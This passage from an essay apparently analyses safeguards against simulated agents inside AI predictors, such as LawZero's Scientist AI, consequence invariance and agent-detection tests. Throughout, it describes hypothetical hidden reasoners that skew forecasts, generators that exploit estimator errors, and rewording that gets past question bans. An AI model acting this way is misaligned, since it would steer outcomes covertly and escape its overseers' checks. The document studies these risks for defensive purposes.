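|---|---|---|
| Grain | The network learns to give only the decision, or to write out the engineer's reasoning first | Heidari and colleagues' comparison of training stages |
| Nesting depth | The engineers know nothing of the forecasting system, think it just counts past approvals, or know that it models them | Li and colleagues' questions about what a partner believes |
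| Access | The network sees only what the engineer has seen, or also sees the managers' secret policy | Zhang's filtered scenes |

This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. All the versions would need to be about equally accurate on ordinary Fridays. Otherwise, they could differ simply because one is a better predictor.

The researchers could test whether the engineer recognizes that she is simulated by deleting the older entries from the build log and seeing whether she starts to act as though nothing she does will ship. In a second version of the scene, the same entries would be missing, but a note would explain that the team had moved to a new server. Comparing the two would show whether she was responding to being simulated or to an incomplete log.

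To test for strategic influence, the researchers could use the earlier check and secretly reverse the managers' policy on launch dates. This shouldn't change the forecast for an engineer who doesn't know about the policy. With 200 runs under each policy and a true approval rate of 77%, there is less than a 2% chance of seeing a gap of at least ten percentage points by chance alone. Because the full design makes twelve comparisons, it would need 4,800 runs for this test, and the researchers should repeat any surprising result.

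If the claim about detail is right, only the versions that write out the engineer's reasoning could respond to the reversed policy. If a version that gives only decisions responded whenever it had access to the policy, even for engineers who had never heard of the forecasting system, the claim would be false for that network. If no version responded, the result would be harder to interpret, because the network might be too weak to exploit the policy or have had no reason to.

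The hardest part would be confirming that the level of detail differed. A network that prints only a decision could still work through some of the engineer's reasoning internally. Written reasoning could also be plausible but unrelated to how the network reached its decision, and Singh and Chaudhary note that such reasoning doesn't always match a model's internal computation. The researchers would therefore have to intervene on the intermediate steps, as Prakash and colleagues did with the drinks. For example, they could alter the engineer's recollection of the outage in March and check whether her decision changes as it would for a person who remembered it differently.

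## Design choices that limit the risk from modelled agents

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers have to choose safeguards without knowing how much the level of detail matters. Few of the available safeguards depend on it. Most change what the predictor learns from, how developers train it or what users may ask.

### Leaving agents out of the data

In the exchange about *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis called training on data without agents the obvious way to stop simulated agents from escaping. A model of physics and biology would be enough to design medical treatments that raise people's intelligence, and a system that proves theorems needs no information about people.

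Leaving agent models out of the predictor would block the first step of the claim about detail, because the predictor would contain nothing that could represent an agent's surroundings. It would also give the predictor less training in working out what something with a goal would do. But the managers would lose forecasts about the engineer, and nobody could use the system as a guardrail for AI agents.

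The commenter who challenged Ruthenis agreed that a simulator of cells is less worrying than a simulator of offices, since agents have little influence over the answers to questions about cells. But agents also decide what gets recorded. Even if a table of protein measurements never mentions people, people chose which proteins to measure, and the dates in the table may skip weekends. A powerful learner could infer a lot about the researchers from such patterns. Ruthenis had considered hiding the patterns by mixing in synthetic data, and thought this might work for mathematics but probably not for physics or biology.

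Questions can also introduce agents into a model built from data without them. If someone gave a very powerful physics simulator a scan of the company's office and asked what happens next, it would have to compute the engineer atom by atom, which is the most detailed emulation possible.

### Finding agents in order to exclude them

Ruthenis also suggested working out what kind of mathematical object an agent is, then preventing the process that builds the world model from including one. This would block the same step as agent-free data, but it requires a test for agents, and researchers have proposed two.

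Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. If x is the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an agent produced it:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})}{P(x\mid \text{agent})\,P(\text{agent})+P(x\mid \text{device})\,P(\text{device})}$$

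The probability of x given "agent" is an average over many possible goals, and the probability given "device" is an average over many possible rules. Both averages give more weight to simpler descriptions.

Suppose a robot that carries post around an office is either an agent heading for one of 50 destinations or a device following one of 1,000 rules, such as "turn left at every wall". Agent and device are equally likely at first, all destinations are equally likely for an agent, and all rules are equally likely for a device. The robot winds between the desks to its charger, a path that only one destination and one rule predict. This path has a probability of 1/50 if the robot is an agent and 1/1,000 if it is a device, so the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of "agent", a probability of 95%. If the robot only rolls down an empty corridor, perhaps 5 destinations and 200 rules predict its path.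 The path then has a probability of 10% for an agent and 20% for a device, so the probability of "agent" falls to 33%.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents in terms of interventions. An agent is, roughly, a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, on a floor that may be icy. An ordinary causal diagram would show the mouse's choice, where it ends up and whether it gets cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a second layer of variables for the mechanisms behind these, such as how slippery the floor is and which side tends to have the cheese.

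An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the mouse chooses differently once the cheese tends to be on the other side, the choice counts as a decision. The cheese counts as a goal if the mouse still responds when getting it has no further effects. The earlier check on the forecasting system, reversing the managers' policy on launch dates, works on the same principle but tests for agency in the predictor instead of in the modelled engineer.

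Neither test measures self-modelling. The robot can score 95% with a map that doesn't show the robot itself, and the mouse doesn't need a concept of a mouse. An emulated engineer might conclude that she is simulated and keep working exactly as before, in which case both tests would give the same result as if she had never had the thought.

A ban based on these tests would also make prediction worse. Orseau and colleagues' method favours "agent" when goals predict behaviour more efficiently than rules do, so a predictor that excluded everything with a high score would lose many of its most efficient descriptions. The commenter expected that removing agents would make a world model extremely unreliable, because agents affect nearly every observation. And because the method uses only behaviour, it can't distinguish a goal description of the engineer from an emulation that acts the same way.

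### Restricting beliefs and options

A designer can instead keep the agent models and limit what they contain. The designer can give a modelled agent only the information that the real one has, as Zhang did with role-playing models, so that it can't use the predictor's private knowledge. A fixed list of permitted options prevents the predictor from finding a destructive plan, but the predictor then also can't foresee the real agent choosing such a plan. Neither restriction helps when the real agent already knows about the predictor.

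In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a stronger restriction, asking questions about a world where the predictor doesn't exist or where someone deletes its answer immediately. This blocks the third step, since the modelled engineer can't achieve anything through a forecast that nobody reads. However, it makes forecasts less accurate about the real world. In the example where a launch announcement makes the engineer embarrassed to delay, the predictor would answer 77%, the managers would announce a date, and she would then approve 83% of the time.

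The restriction can also create the freedom it was meant to remove. The probability of Y given an assumption X is

$$P(Y\mid X)=\frac{P(X\text{ and }Y)}{P(X)}$$

If X contradicts the training data, the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability are both zero, so any answer satisfies the formula. For example, a manager might ask the predictor to assume that the company has never had a forecasting system, although the training data include years of that system's forecasts. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hidden agent could then choose an answer for its effects. They therefore propose requiring consistent assumptions and having a second copy of the system check whether revealing an answer could do harm.

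One online critic doubted that a predictor could be kept from detecting its own influence for long, because its answers change the world and those changes appear in later data. The predictor could in effect send information to itself without representing that it was doing so.

### Attributing statements to their sources

LawZero's Scientist AI keeps people in its data but rewrites their statements as records of who said what. If the engineer wrote "The release is sound", the rewritten record reads "On Thursday, the engineer wrote that the release is sound", which is true even if the release is broken. Whether the release is sound becomes an unobserved cause of the statement, and training requires the predictor to give that cause a probability whenever it explains why someone made the claim. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary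 language model would start to repeat the claims, whereas the Scientist AI would learn more about the people making them.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this removes the incentive to imitate goal-directed or deceptive writing. The safeguard therefore targets the predictor's own behaviour and does not block any of the three steps inside an agent model. It could even make agent models more detailed, because to explain why the engineer said the release was sound, the predictor has to consider whether she had read the test report and whether she had a reason to lie.

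Developers would have to convert an enormous amount of text, and under this design they can't start from an existing language model. In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but give no finished method for it. They also assume that the predictor will learn to answer factual questions in fields where nearly all its data are reports of what people said.

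The unobserved causes might change meaning during training, so that "the release is sound" comes to mean something like "a competent engineer would call the release sound". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the project, Bengio said he had arguments against such a drift but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing for it by comparing how the system and a normal language model use words.

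### Training without feedback on consequences

LawZero's *consequence invariance* rule forbids training a predictor on the effects of its forecasts. This prevents training from rewarding the predictor for strategic influence. It doesn't stop the predictor from accurately reporting that an engineer is trying to influence the forecast.

A ban on this kind of feedback could make it harder to learn about causes. Another online critic argued that a system that never acts can find correlations but can't tell which way causation runs. A reader replied that some readily available assumptions can help, such as that causes come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The data can also include other people's experiments, such as medical trials. Bengio and colleagues allow separate, explicit software to run searches or simulations for the predictor, as long as nobody trains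 the predictor on the effects of its answers.

Removing the incentive still leaves the possibility that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. For their 2026 argument, Bengio and colleagues choose a specific harm and call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, would raise the odds of that harm by more than a set limit. They group all possible predictors by their *loss*, a measure of how far they are from the ideal answers. At every stage of training, they prove,

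$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users to cause severe harm. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They stress that the 1% is only an illustration and that their theorem doesn't assume independence.

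A hidden reasoner's errors would not be independent. A single goal could produce all 10,000 of them, just as a short program in Christiano's argument can contain a civilization with elaborate plans. The risk therefore depends on the share of predictors that contain such a reasoner, which can't be found by multiplying error rates. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. They also say that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice. Tests could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but they can't prove the claim.

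### Agents inside the hypotheses

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues discussed agents hidden in the predictor's theories of the world, citing Christiano's argument. They gave two reasons to expect few such agents. A theory with an added goal is longer and therefore less probable from the start, and scheming would use up computation that the theory needs for accurate predictions. They added that this threat needs more research.

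The first reason assumes that the manipulative theory is an honest theory with an agent added, but Christiano's manipulators come from a different and possibly shorter theory. The second reason is stronger against a simulated civilization than against an efficient general reasoner, which might predict well because it reasons well.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that the ideal predictor can contain models of malicious agents without being one. If such an agent were the best explanation of the data, users could find it by asking for explanations. The predictor would also predict harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

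This is convincing for a malicious agent that the predictor describes from outside, such as a saboteur at the company, but less so for an agent inside the hypothesis that generates the forecasts, because that agent could make the forecasts of harm too low. The theorem wouldn't reveal the problem, because it measures danger by the ideal predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that whether those estimates cover the relevant hazards is a separate question, and they have to assume that the ideal predictor behind the guardrail is safe enough. A critic of an earlier guarantee for the same project called this kind of reasoning circular, because confirming that the world model is adequate would require much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

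### A free generator and a neutral estimator

The Scientist AI has two parts, a *generator* that proposes explanations and an *estimator* that assigns them probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them neutrally. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover.

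Step-by-step reasoning about the engineer could therefore take place in the generator without determining the forecast. Suppose the generator suggests that one of the failed tests affects the payment code. The estimator gives this a probability of 20%, and gives her a 25% chance of approving if it is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The forecast is

$$0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.9=0.77$$

If the estimator is perfectly consistent, the calculation gives the same result with any explanation, so the forecast is 77% whichever one the generator suggests. This blocks the third step for anything that can act only through the generator. A real estimator will be slightly inconsistent, though, and a generator with a goal could look for explanations that the estimator misjudges. Checking several explanations for each forecast also takes more computation than answering directly.

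The separation doesn't guarantee that the estimator reports everything it has learned. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it has learned *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. The Scientist AI has to express its explanations in ordinary language, which should make a hidden goal easier to find. But Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and they call ELK only partly solved. In his talk, Bengio argued that a guardrail doesn't need a full solution. He expects the guardrail's confident statements to be reliable given enough data and computation, and it can block an action whenever its estimate is uncertain.

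### Asking about answers it might give

LawZero handles forecasts that affect events by training the estimator on questions of the form "You may give a different answer, but if you answered q, how likely would Y be?" For the engineer whose chance of approving is 0.56 + 0.2q after a forecast of q, the correct replies are 66% for a forecast of 50%, 70% for 70% and 74% for 90%. Training rewards the estimator for getting each reply right. Because q is fixed in the question, the estimator can't gain by choosing a forecast that changes the outcome. Separate software then releases the 70% forecast, because the engineer's chance of approving after that forecast is also 70%.

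This blocks strategic influence by the estimator when someone has to choose a forecast. But Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. The managers see what happens after the forecast they receive and never learn what would have happened after the others. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the data small artificial situations in which forecasts visibly affect outcomes, but the estimator would still have to apply what it learned from them to real offices and banks.

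Several different forecasts may each be accurate once their own effects are counted, as with the bank, where forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would all come true. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing among such forecasts without regard to consequences, for instance by picking the one that commits least about the future. For the bank that is presumably 60%, so the rule would leave it with a 60% chance of a run when 10% was possible. Bengio and colleagues also allow the software to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, under criteria that people can inspect. That would protect the bank, but someone must decide what counts as harm, and the system as a whole would then be openly steering events.

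### Banning questions about agents

Under the last safeguard, Fornasiere and colleagues would let members of the public ask only about facts, not about how agents behave. This would exclude questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out forbidden or harmful questions. The researchers are optimistic that these limits may be enough for a safe public version.

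The ban targets ascribed optimization that users ask for. It would also stop users from turning the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answer. A commenter on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues described a similar change, in which someone turns a classifier that grades chess moves into a player just by labelling its outputs as moves, without any change to the network.

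The ban would block many legitimate questions, including the managers' original one about the engineer. Users could still ask whether the release will ship on Friday, but the predictor would need a model of her to answer, so the ban would block none of the three steps inside the predictor. Rewording can also get around the ban. "Which changes would get this release out by Friday?" mentions no agent, but the best answer may still include a forged sign-off. An online critic made the same point about asking how to cure cancer, since the answer could include building an AI agent to do it. Only the filter for harmful questions would be left to block such questions.

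LawZero can't extend the ban to the guardrail. Some guardrail questions, such as whether running a certain piece of code would create a security risk, don't require modelling an agent because the action is given. But if an AI agent asks for the password to the company's servers, the risk depends on what the agent would do with it.
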